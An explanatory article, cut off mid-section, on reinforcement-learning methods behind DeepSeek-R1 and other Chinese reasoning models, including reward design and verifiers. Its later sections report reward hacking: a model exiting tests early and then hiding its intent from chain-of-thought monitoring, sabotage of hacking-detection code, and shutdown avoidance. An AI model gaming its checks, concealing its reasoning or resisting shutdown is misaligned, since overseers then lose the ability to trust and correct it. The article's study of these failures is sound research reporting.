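# How Chinese labs trained reasoning models in 2025: reinforcement learning after DeepSeek-R1

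## DeepSeek-R1's training recipe and the reports that followed

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token (a short word or a piece of one) in web pages, books and code. The resulting base model can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to shape its answers. The simplest kind is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

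Before 2025 the scores usually came from human preferences. People compared pairs of answers, developers trained a second network (a reward model) to predict which answer people would pick, and the language model then learned to write answers that this network rated highly. This method suits tone and helpfulness, which are matters of judgement, but it is an indirect way to teach arithmetic. A program can compare a model's answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or check its code by running the tests supplied with a programming task. Such a score is called a verifiable reward. The term is slightly older than DeepSeek's work. *SmolTulu* (2024) defined RL with verifiable rewards as using fixed right-or-wrong scores in place of a learned reward model.

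The other ingredient is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer. Researchers had known for years that asking a model to think step by step raises its accuracy. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason this way at great length, but published little about the method. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1 in January 2025 with its weights and a description of its training. By August six other Chinese labs had published their own reports.

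### R1-Zero and GRPO

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, and a product, R1. Both start from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for any one token. The team trained R1-Zero without SFT because they hypothesized that human worked solutions might limit what the model would try. They used a fixed prompt to tell the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. They used one rule-based reward for correct final answers and another for following the format, and did not score the reasoning itself.

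The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and training ran for 10,400 steps. Average accuracy on AIME 2024, a US school mathematics competition with integer answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common answer across several samples raised it to 86.7%. Answers grew steadily longer, although the training did not reward length. DeepSeek counted uses of ten reflective words, such as "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found them five to seven times as frequent by the end. "Wait" was nearly absent early on and became common only after step 8,000.

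The algorithm behind this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Its main predecessor, PPO (proximal policy optimization), trains an extra network to estimate how well an answer is likely to score, and that network takes memory and careful tuning. GRPO does without it and compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. For a question the model samples $G$ answers $o_1, \dots, o_G$, which earn rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$. The advantage of answer $i$, meaning how much better or worse it did than the group, is

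$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. Written out token by token, training then maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}\Big)\right]$$

$\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer. The clip function limits how much one batch can change the model. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a good answer by more than 20% does not increase the objective further. The last term, with weight $\beta$, penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek periodically replaced that copy with a newer one so that the model could still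 change substantially over thousands of steps.

If only the first of four answers is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Training then makes every token of the right answer somewhat more likely, including any clumsy steps, and every token of the wrong answers less likely. With one success in sixteen, the right answer's advantage would be 3.87, so training reinforces rare successes more strongly. But if all the answers are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model therefore learns nothing from a problem it never solves, which matters a good deal for what RL can add.

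### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. The model was also weak at writing and open-ended questions. R1 fixes these problems with four stages of training.

The first is a cold start, a small round of fine-tuning on long worked solutions. The team sampled solutions from R1-Zero and kept the ones with correct answers and a readable format. Annotators rewrote some in a conversational first person, and a language model then rewrote more in the same style. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand of these. R1 reasons in the first person because of this step, and DeepSeek warns that the style is a result of engineering, not a sign of human-like intelligence.

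The second stage is RL on reasoning problems, much as for R1-Zero, with a further reward for sticking to one language. For the third, the team sampled many solutions from the resulting model, kept about 600,000 correct ones, and added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and the like. It then went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned that afresh on the whole set, so the third model inherits the second one's reasoning by imitation. The last stage is a second round of RL, which mixes checkable problems with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. (The helpfulness model is where DeepSeek saw reward hacking.)

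Guo and colleagues give scores after each stage. ArenaHard is a test of general helpfulness in which another language model judges the answers.

| Model | Latest training | AIME 2024 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL only, straight from the base model | 77.9 | 53.6 |
| R1 Dev1 | Cold start | 59.0 | 77.0 |
| R1 Dev2 | RL on reasoning | 74.0 | 73.2 |
| R1 Dev3 | SFT on about 800,000 samples | 78.1 | 75.6 |
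| R1 | Second RL, reasoning and preferences | 79.8 | 92.3 |

AIME and ArenaHard scores mostly changed at different stages. Reasoning RL raised the AIME score by 15 points and lowered ArenaHard by nearly 4, while the final stage raised ArenaHard by about 17 and barely changed AIME. R1-Zero scored higher than the finished R1 on some hard tests, with 75.8 against 71.5 on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and 88.1 against 78.8 on China's 2024 school olympiad. The longer pipeline did improve programming, raising the rating on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from R1-Zero's 1,444 to R1's 2,029. These scores date from early 2025, when they put R1 about level with o1, and newer models have since scored much higher.

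DeepSeek reports using 147,000 GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips: 101,000 for R1-Zero, 5,000 for making the SFT data and 41,000 for R1. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, that comes to $294,000. This is at most about a twentieth of what DeepSeek actually spent, because it excludes earlier trials on a smaller model and the base model, which cost about $6 million according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

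Some of this was not public when the other labs were working. The January preprint described R1-Zero, the four stages, the 800,000 samples, the experiments in distillation (training smaller models on R1's outputs) and some failed attempts. The version that *Nature* published on 17 September 2025 added the cost, the scores after each stage, the detailed training settings, a breakdown of the RL problems and a long safety evaluation. It also changed R1-Zero's headline AIME score, which was 71.0% in the preprint. *Scientific American* reports that DeepSeek responded to peer reviewers by clarifying technical details and toning down its descriptions of the model as human-like.

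### Whether RL created the reasoning

DeepSeek says that RL produced the reasoning. Guo and colleagues write that, given the right incentives, the model "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies". The competing explanation is that V3-Base could already reason this way occasionally, and RL made it do so nearly every time.

The main evidence for the rival account comes from sampling a model many times. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k with $k$ in the hundreds is closer to a measure of what the model can do at all. The paper compares Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions trained with RL on maths. The RL versions scored higher at $k=1$, but the base models overtook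 them on every maths benchmark once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL version at $k=128$. In the paper's own training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 fell.

They also found that the AIME 2024 problems the RL model could solve were nearly a subset of those the base model could solve, and that the base model assigned high probability to the RL model's solutions. RL tends to make a model's answers less varied, which might explain the lost coverage, but raising the sampling randomness to compensate did not close the gap. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled by fine-tuning on R1's outputs stayed well above its base model along the whole curve, presumably because it learned from a stronger model.

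One objection is that pass@k rewards luck. AIME answers are integers below 1,000, so a model with hundreds of tries will sometimes reach the right one through bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an answer only if the chain of thought is also correct, and on that measure RL helps at every value of $k$. The objection is fair for maths, but it probably doesn't overturn the finding. Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought for the hardest school-level problems each model could solve. In a small sample, they found at least one sound chain for 24 of 25 problems from the base model and 23 of 25 from the RL version. Their programming results are stronger evidence, because the base models caught up there as well and guessing is nearly impossible when a program must pass a full set of tests.

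GRPO's arithmetic gives an independent reason to expect some kind of ceiling. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems most in need of new reasoning patterns are the ones on which every answer fails, so they provide no learning signal. It proposes ordering the problems by difficulty. The ceiling could then rise, because a model that gets better at problems on the edge of its ability may start to occasionally solve problems it never solved before, and those problems would then provide a signal.

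In 2025, researchers at NVIDIA tested longer training under the name ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a broad mix of tasks and reported that it solved some problems the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. By contrast, *The Invisible Leash* (2025) concludes that the usual recipe mainly preserves the set of problems a base model can solve. It also notes the counter-argument that the base model overtakes the trained one, given enough attempts, only in domains where the base model already had plenty of training.

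This is nearly impossible to check with commercial models, because outsiders don't know what the base model was trained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided the problem by training their own 100-million-parameter models on synthetic word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then applied GRPO with problems of varying length, and counted a solution only if every step was right. On problems of 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but did not change pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. When the RL problems needed 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the earlier training but not wholly out of reach, pass@128 on the longer problems rose by as much as 42%. RL also extended the models' skills to a new kind of story if at least 1% of the earlier training text had included that kind,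 but failed to do so at 0.1%.

The experiment used tiny models on artificial arithmetic problems, so its particular thresholds will not carry over to a model like V3-Base. Still, it shows that both camps can be right about their own data, and its design addresses the complaint about lucky guesses.

Training with random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gain is surprising because random rewards carry no information about which answer is right and the advantages average out to zero, so it seems the model should learn nothing. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the dispute, notes that Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse when trained the same way.

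One possible explanation for the gains from meaningless rewards is memorization. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama 3.1 8B for only 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on such rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Formatting probably contributes too. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the official chat template sharply lowers the Qwen base models' starting scores, so some of the later gain may be recovery from that drop. Others attribute the gains to clipping, which can favour whatever the model already tends to write, or argue that random rewards harm strong models less.

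The last idea cannot be the full explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) took two checkpoints of the same OLMo-2 model, from before and after a short extra phase of training, and gave both the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The outcomes differed, so something the model had already learned must matter. *Checking the Checkers* treats the cause as still open. There is less dispute that a rising score on a benchmark older than the model is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward.

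The random-reward gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, whose problems were newer than the models. R1 scored 75% on AIME 2025, which also postdates its training, so memorised answers cannot explain most of its ability. However, DeepSeek says in its supplement that the maths and code in V3-Base's training text had exposed the model to many reasoning traces, which let it produce plausible candidate solutions for RL to select from. The company also told the *Nature* referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that a base model trained on the web will have taken in AI-written text.

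To address that worry, DeepSeek ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before o1 and so could not have seen o1-style reasoning. The RL-trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. The improvement therefore did not need o1 traces, though it may have depended on the many ordinary worked solutions in a maths model's training text. The base model clearly matters too, because in DeepSeek's early trials 7-billion and 16-billion-parameter models showed no meaningful improvement on AIME after RL, while larger models improved a great deal.

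In the stage table, training on a few thousand rewritten R1-Zero solutions raised V3-Base's AIME score to 59.0%, from the 15.6% at which R1-Zero's training began. V3-Base may already have had most of the ability and needed little training to use it, or the solutions may have taught it methods that R1-Zero had needed thousands of RL steps to find. Measuring how many problems V3-Base and R1-Zero each solve as the number of tries increases would help to distinguish these explanations, but Yue and colleagues worked with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, the largest about a twentieth the size of V3-Base. DeepSeek does report that R1 solves 90.0% of AIME 2024 within 64 tries, though this would be more informative alongside the same figure for its base model. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the *Nature*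 paper, calls it premature to draw conclusions about what goes on inside these models. Most likely, RL mainly taught V3-Base to solve reliably what it had solved only occasionally, and also enabled it to solve some problems it couldn't before, though nobody has measured how many.

### The other reports

Not all the work that followed R1 derived from it. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, Du and colleagues, 2025) was published on 22 January, within days of R1's release, so the model it describes cannot descend from R1. The two teams worked separately but arrived at much the same recipe. Kimi's used no tree search, no network to estimate the value of partial answers, and no reward model that scores individual steps. DeepSeek had tried tree search and step-by-step rewards and dropped both. *Kimi k1.5* reports a score of 77.5 on AIME.

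The later reports could build on both. The months below are when the technical reports came out, some of them a few weeks after the models. Where two sizes appear, the smaller is the number of parameters the model uses for each token.

| Model | Lab | Report (2025) | Parameters | Long-reasoning model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | January | Not published | Yes, with a short-answer version |
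| Seed1.5-Thinking | ByteDance | April | 200 billion, 20 billion active | Yes |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | May | 0.6 billion to 235 billion (largest: 22 billion active) | Switchable |
| MiMo | Xiaomi | May | 7 billion | Yes |
| MiniMax-M1 | MiniMax | June | 456 billion, 46 billion active | Yes |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July | About 1 trillion, 32 billion active | No |
| GLM-4.5 | Zhipu | August | 355 billion, 32 billion active | Switchable |

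## Choosing problems and rewards, and preventing reward hacking

Reinforcement learning makes a model better at whatever earns reward, so the choice of problems and checkers largely determines what the model learns. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task as intended. Even a question with four options has such a flaw, because a model that guesses at random will be right a quarter of the time.

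### Filtering the problems

Moonshot's Kimi Team removed multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions from k1.5's training set. They worried that a model could reach a right answer through wrong reasoning, and that training would then reinforce that reasoning. For general questions, they also had a model guess the answer without writing out any reasoning, and dropped the question if any of eight guesses was right. This filter is demanding, since eight random guesses among four options would include at least one right answer about 90% of the time.

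Other labs rewrote multiple-choice questions as open ones so they could use them, but DeepSeek kept the original format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options each, about a quarter of the reasoning problems. R1 still became a strong model, so such questions evidently don't ruin a training run, though some lucky guesses must have been rewarded.

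ByteDance altered some maths problems so that the answer would be a whole number, which is easy to check. But Xiaomi kept the original problems, and *MiMo* (2025) gives reward hacking as the reason, presumably because whole numbers are also easier to guess.

Difficulty matters because GRPO learns nothing from a question when all the sampled answers earn the same reward. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of 16 answers contains both right and wrong ones with probability

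$$1-p^{16}-(1-p)^{16}$$

This is practically 1 at $p=0.5$, 0.81 at $p=0.9$, and only 0.15 at $p=0.99$. Most labs therefore had a model attempt each problem several times before training, and measured the problem's difficulty by the pass rate (the share of correct answers). The table shows how four of them selected maths problems.

| Model | Multiple-choice questions | Model that attempted each problem | Problems kept |
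|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi k1.5 | Removed | Its own fine-tuned version, 10 times | All but the easiest |
| Seed1.5-Thinking | Rewritten | ByteDance's Doubao-Pro 1.5, several times | Those with at least one wrong answer |
| MiMo | Removed | Its own fine-tuned version, 16 times | Pass rate of 90% or less |
| MiniMax-M1 | Rewritten | A strong reasoning model, 10 times | Pass rate above 0 and below 90% |

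A problem's pass rate depends on which model attempts it. The strong model in *MiniMax-M1* (2025) might solve a problem half the time even if the model being trained has no chance of solving it. But a strong model is better at exposing faulty problems, since a problem it never solves may have a wrong reference answer. Xiaomi used both kinds of model, first dropping problems that advanced reasoning models could not solve, then removing about half of the rest because they were too easy for its own model.

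MiniMax reduced several hundred thousand maths problems to nearly 50,000, and Xiaomi ended up with 100,000. Alibaba used only 3,995 problems for Qwen3's reasoning RL, choosing ones that were as hard as possible but still learnable. A large set apparently isn't essential if the problems are well matched to the model.

Dropping every unsolved problem wastes some that are merely hard. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) describes ByteDance's more careful way to find bad reference answers. The team sampled answers from several leading models. If the answers agreed with each other but not with the reference, or took very little reasoning, the team treated the reference as suspect and had human experts check it. This takes more work, but it can save a good problem whose reference answer is wrong.

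Filtering before training isn't enough, because the model keeps improving. Moonshot tracked k1.5's success rate on each problem and sampled problems in proportion to their failure rate, so one solved 20% of the time came up four times as often as one solved 80% of the time. When training MiMo, Xiaomi threw out groups of answers that were all right or all wrong, and generated more to fill the batch. Xiaomi had to discard more groups as the model improved. Deleting the solved problems made training unstable, so the team moved them to a separate pool and drew from it with a probability of 10%. This kept updates stable and wasted fewer samples.

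Hard programming problems had the opposite trouble, because DeepSeek's rule of rewarding only programs that pass every test can leave a model with no reward. Xiaomi borrowed a solution from the International Olympiad in Informatics, which gives points for parts of a problem. The team had several models attempt each problem and grouped the tests by how often the models' programs passed them. Under the strict version of the reward, a program earns a group's points only if it passes every test in that group and in all the easier ones. The soft version gives points for each test passed.

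Suppose a problem has three groups of tests worth equal points, and a program passes all the tests in the easy group and half the tests in each of the other two. It earns nothing under DeepSeek's rule, a third of the points under the strict version and two thirds under the soft one. The soft version gives the most feedback, but it is easier to exploit. If the correct output is usually "no", a program that always prints "no" will earn points.

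### Checking the answers

A rule-based checker extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference, while a model verifier uses a language model to judge whether the two match. DeepSeek and Xiaomi used only rules to score reasoning during RL. ByteDance and Moonshot used model verifiers for maths, and MiniMax used one for science and factual questions whose answers can take many valid forms.

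A model verifier is useful because the same answer can be written in different ways. If the reference is 524288 and the model writes $2^{19}$, a checker that compares text will reject a correct answer. A mathematics library can handle this case but will fail on others. ByteDance reports that even its first model verifier accepted this match only some of the time.

When a checker rejects a correct answer, training can make that answer less likely. Suppose two of four answers are right, but the checker rejects one of them because of how it is written. With correct rewards of 1, 1, 0, 0, that answer would have an advantage of +1. With the mistaken rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0, its advantage is −0.58.

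ByteDance's plain verifier reads the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, then outputs yes or no according to human-written principles. The team then trained a second verifier to reason before deciding, treating verification as another checkable task alongside the maths problems. They compared the two on 456 human-labelled cases, chosen because the plain verifier was unstable on them. The plain verifier was right 82.7% of the time and the reasoning verifier 99.3%, but this selection exaggerates the usual gap. On training examples, the plain verifier scored above 98% and the reasoning verifier above 99%. The reasoning verifier uses a lot of GPU time.

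Moonshot found a similar difference. It trained two reward models to judge maths answers against a reference, each on about 800,000 examples. In manual spot checks, the model that output only a score was right 84.4% of the time, and the one that reasoned first was right 98.5% of the time. Moonshot used the second to train k1.5.

MiniMax tested its verifier in a way closer to how training uses it. The verifier picked the best of $N$ answers, and MiniMax compared the accuracy of its picks with pass@N. A perfect verifier would pick a correct answer whenever there was one, so the gap between the two numbers measures the verifier's mistakes.

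DeepSeek objected to model verifiers because they are open to reward hacking in large-scale RL and retraining them takes a lot of compute. But it used DeepSeek-V3 to judge some of the answers it collected for supervised fine-tuning. This use is safer because the model producing the answers isn't updated after every verdict to score higher with the judge.

Outside research mostly supports DeepSeek's worry. In 2025 Yuzhen Huang and colleagues compared rule-based and model-based verifiers for maths. Rule-based verifiers often rejected correct answers in unfamiliar formats. Model-based verifiers did better on a fixed set of answers, but a model trained against them could learn to produce patterns that they wrongly accepted. That same year, Yulai Zhao and colleagues found that a lone colon, or an empty opening such as "Thought process:", could get a favourable verdict from many language-model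 judges. They noticed the problem when a training run collapsed and the model produced little else.

So 99% accuracy on a fixed set does not guarantee similar accuracy during training. Training reinforces any answer that the verifier wrongly rewards, so a flaw that is rare in ordinary answers can become common. Reasoning before the verdict probably makes flaws harder to find, and ByteDance gives this as one of its reasons for using it, but the 456 cases tested ambiguous answers, not deliberate attacks.

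### Rewards for tasks with no single right answer

A program can't check whether a story is good, so Alibaba combined three types of reward for Qwen3's general training, which covered more than 20 kinds of task. Rules checked things like format and whether responses followed explicit instructions. An older Qwen model scored responses against a reference answer where one existed. For everything else, Alibaba trained a reward model on human preferences.

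ByteDance and MiniMax preferred to compare two answers. ByteDance's reward is the probability its reward model assigns to "yes" when asked whether one response is better than another. ByteDance found that this made training on a mix of open-ended and checkable tasks more stable, perhaps because it produces fewer extreme scores.

MiniMax compared each response with a stored reference answer and scored it −1 if worse, 0 if similar and 1 if better. It chose the references by running a Swiss-style tournament among candidate answers from various models. The three-point scale limits how much reward a response can gain by exploiting the judge, but such responses can still score 1 every time.

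*Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model that judges its own work. K2 writes several responses to a prompt, then compares them in pairs using written rubrics. The core rubrics cover clarity, engaging conversation and an objective tone. To keep K2's judgement from drifting, Moonshot kept training it on problems with checkable answers, hoping the improvement would carry over to judging writing and advice.

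Two further rules target reward hacking. A response must not open by praising the user or the question, and must not explain why it is a good response, because both are easy ways to impress a judge. But the rubrics also discourage disclaimers and favour a single clear recommendation, so the model can score well by sounding confident without being more accurate. Moonshot admits that the model may sound more certain than it should as a result.

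### Reward hacking in the labs' own training

DeepSeek's clearest case of reward hacking came from its reward model for helpfulness. For this model, DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair of answers four times with the order randomised, and the team kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. The team also kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall. Even so, when DeepSeek trained with this reward, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell.

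*DeepSeek-R1* attributes this to flaws in the reward model, which the language model learned to exploit. That is plausible, but a falling programming score doesn't prove it. Training on one kind of task can weaken another even when the reward is perfect, and R1's ArenaHard score had already dropped during the reasoning stage. Having people rate the answers would have been a more direct test, because hacking implies that the answers were not getting more helpful.

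DeepSeek limited the model's exposure to preference rewards by using them only in the last 400 of the final RL stage's 1,700 steps. This leaves the flaw in those rewards in place, but training stops before the model has fully exploited it.

MiniMax's reward model preferred long answers to better short ones, so the language model could gain reward by padding its answers. The team first tried to fix the reward model before RL, using more varied examples, deliberately misleading ones and changes to the architecture. According to *MiniMax-M1*, such fixes often failed once RL began. A likely reason is that they could only cover answers the team already had, while RL kept producing new ones.

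MiniMax then monitored length during training. If answers grew longer without solving more tasks or reasoning in more depth, the team immediately recalibrated the reward model. It also clipped and normalised rewards to reduce the effect of extreme scores. The lab describes these measures only in general terms, so it is hard to tell how well they worked. Monitoring during training makes sense for a flaw that appears only once a model is optimised against the reward model, but the team has to know which flaw to look for, since a length monitor would not detect that a model had learned to flatter.

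### Whether rule-based rewards prevent hacking

Xiaomi used only rule-based rewards to avoid reward hacking, and Alibaba credits well-designed rules with preventing it. In *GLM-4.5* (2025), Zhipu extends the idea to agents, which are models that take many steps with tools. It concentrated agent training on web search and programming because it could check every action or answer there automatically, and it describes these rewards as reliable.

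Rules prevent some kinds of hacking, since flattering wording has no effect on a program that compares two numbers. But a model can still reach a correct answer through bad reasoning, or write a faulty program that passes the tests. On the guessable questions that Moonshot excluded, a rule could work exactly as written and still reward the model for guessing.

Many programming problems on the web come without tests, so Moonshot had a model write programs to generate them. Moonshot produced 50 tests per problem and ran them on 10 solutions known to be correct. A test counted as valid if at least 7 of the 10 solutions gave matching results, and a problem qualified for training if at least 9 of the 10 passed all the valid tests. Of 1,000 contest problems, 323 entered the training set.

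This procedure guards against tests that reject correct programs, but not against tests that accept incorrect ones. For R1's cold-start programming problems, DeepSeek also ran solutions known to be wrong and picked tests that exposed their errors. Without that step, a weak set of tests can reward a program that handles only easy inputs.

Models that work on real software have more ways to cheat, because they may be able to change the tests or the program that runs the tests. OpenAI researchers reported in March 2025 that one of their models, during RL on programming tasks, had learned to end the test program early so that it registered a pass. The cheating was visible in the model's chain of thought, where it often wrote out its plan. When the researchers penalised such thoughts, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

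ImpossibleBench, released in October 2025, measures this tendency by altering tests so that they contradict the written instructions. A model can pass only by violating the instructions. On one version built from real software problems, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. GPT-5 is an American model, and newer models may behave differently, but Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax were training on the same kind of task in 2025, using real GitHub issues with tests that a program could run.

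Rule-based rewards are therefore a good defence against reward hacking when the answer is hard to guess and the model can't tamper with the checker. Competition maths with unusual answers comes close to meeting both conditions. Software engineering doesn't, so it also needs hidden tests, files the model can't edit, and someone to read a sample of the solutions that passed.

### Whether hacking spreads to other conduct

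The labs mostly discuss reward hacking as a loss of quality. DeepSeek's evidence is a programming score, MiniMax worried about padding, and Moonshot's concern with k1.5 was faulty reasoning. *Kimi K2* comes closest to treating hacking as dishonesty. Moonshot added a check for responses that falsely claim to have followed an instruction, and describes such claims as deceptive. The check is meant to get instructions followed, not to find out whether a model that learns to cheat on one task behaves worse elsewhere.

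In November 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether learning to reward hack affects a model's other behaviour. They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with RL on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable. Once the model learned to cheat, its behaviour also worsened outside those tasks. It cooperated with malicious requests and reasoned about hiding its goals. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Standard safety training on chat-like prompts made the model behave well in conversation, but much of the misbehaviour in agentic tasks remained.

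Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the spread to other bad behaviour, even though the model still cheated. The model seems to have generalised from doing something it took to be forbidden, and probably not from the cheating itself.

Mia Taylor and colleagues had found a milder version of the effect in August 2025 using only supervised fine-tuning. They trained models on harmless examples of gaming a grader, in tasks such as writing poems and simple functions. The models went on to game graders in new settings, and GPT-4.1 also showed some unrelated harmful behavior, such as trying to avoid being shut down. They also trained two Qwen3 models, but their abstract reports the unrelated harm only for GPT-4.1.

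Neither experiment shows that R1 or MiniMax-M1 became less trustworthy in this way. Anthropic chose tasks that were easy to cheat on and made sure the model knew how. Padding an answer or guessing an integer may not be something a model has learned to classify as cheating, in which case rewarding it is less likely to lead to wider misbehaviour. The risk is more serious for models trained to repair software, because skipping a test plainly goes against the purpose of the task. A lab that tracked only benchmark scores and answer lengths would be unlikely to notice that a model had become less trustworthy.

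## Running the training and adding other skills

Once a lab has problems and rewards, it has to run RL for hundreds or thousands of steps without the model's output degrading. It then has to add skills that competition problems don't teach. Some of the labs' failures came from small details of the update rule or from rounding errors.

### Clipping and rare words

GRPO clips the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, so that one batch can't change the model too much. But when MiniMax first tried GRPO on its base model, long chains of thought didn't develop. The team traced this to the clipping of words such as "However", "Recheck" and "Wait", which often appear where a model starts to reconsider. The base model rarely used them, so even a small rise in their probability produced a large ratio.

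Suppose "Wait" has a probability of 0.01 when the model writes an answer, and the answer is correct, so the token's advantage is positive. MiniMax made 16 rounds of updates from each batch of answers. If the early rounds raise the probability to 0.03, the ratio of new to old probability is 3. With a limit of 1.2, GRPO's objective for this token is fixed at 1.2 times the advantage, so the token has no effect on later updates from that batch. A common word that starts at 0.9 never reaches the limit, because its probability can't exceed 1 and its ratio therefore can't exceed 1.11.

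MiniMax's solution, called CISPO, caps the ratio but keeps the token. In the notation used earlier for GRPO, it maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_{i}|o_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\text{sg}(\hat\rho_{i,t})\,A_i\,\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})\right]$$

$$\hat\rho_{i,t}=\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives the token, and sg (stop-gradient) means training treats the capped ratio as a fixed weight. With a cap of 1.2, "Wait" gets a weight of 1.2 instead of 3, and the update still makes it more likely. MiniMax tuned only the cap and set the lower limit so low that it had no effect. Capping the weights biases the updates slightly.

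MiniMax tested CISPO against GRPO and ByteDance's DAPO by training the Qwen2.5-32B base model on the same maths problems with each. CISPO scored higher on AIME 2024 than the other two after the same number of steps, and it matched DAPO's score in half the steps. DAPO keeps GRPO's clipping but raises the upper limit, typically from 1.2 to 1.28. That lets the probability of "Wait" rise from 0.01 to only 0.0128 before clipping, compared with 0.012 under GRPO, so it isn't surprising that DAPO was less effective than CISPO.

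DeepSeek avoided the problem more simply, by setting $\varepsilon$ to 10 in R1's first round of RL. This puts the upper limit on the ratio at 11 and removes the lower limit, so a ratio of 3 is not clipped. The problem therefore comes from tight clipping rather than GRPO itself, though very loose clipping can make training unstable.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, compared these methods independently, in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU hours. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate $R$ on held-out problems as training compute $C$ increased:

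$$R-R_0=\frac{R_{\max}-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $R_{\max}$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed to reach half of the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. On an 8-billion-parameter model, CISPO and GSPO both had much higher ceilings than DAPO. GSPO is an Alibaba method that calculates one ratio for the whole answer instead of one per token.

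However, the difference in ceilings mostly disappeared once Khatri and colleagues combined CISPO with their other improvements. When they replaced CISPO with DAPO in that full recipe, the model had a similar ceiling but learned more slowly, with an efficiency slope of 1.77 instead of 2.01. CISPO also worked across a wider range of clip settings. Its main benefits are probably speed and easier tuning, and a lab with a good recipe and a well-tuned DAPO might train a model about as strong.

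### Updates with and without a value model

Moonshot's rule for k1.5 has no clipping. For each problem the model samples $k$ answers $y_1,\dots,y_k$ with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_k$ and mean reward $\bar r$, and training follows the gradient

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left[(r_j-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_j)-\frac{\tau}{2}\nabla\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_j)}\right)^2\right]$$

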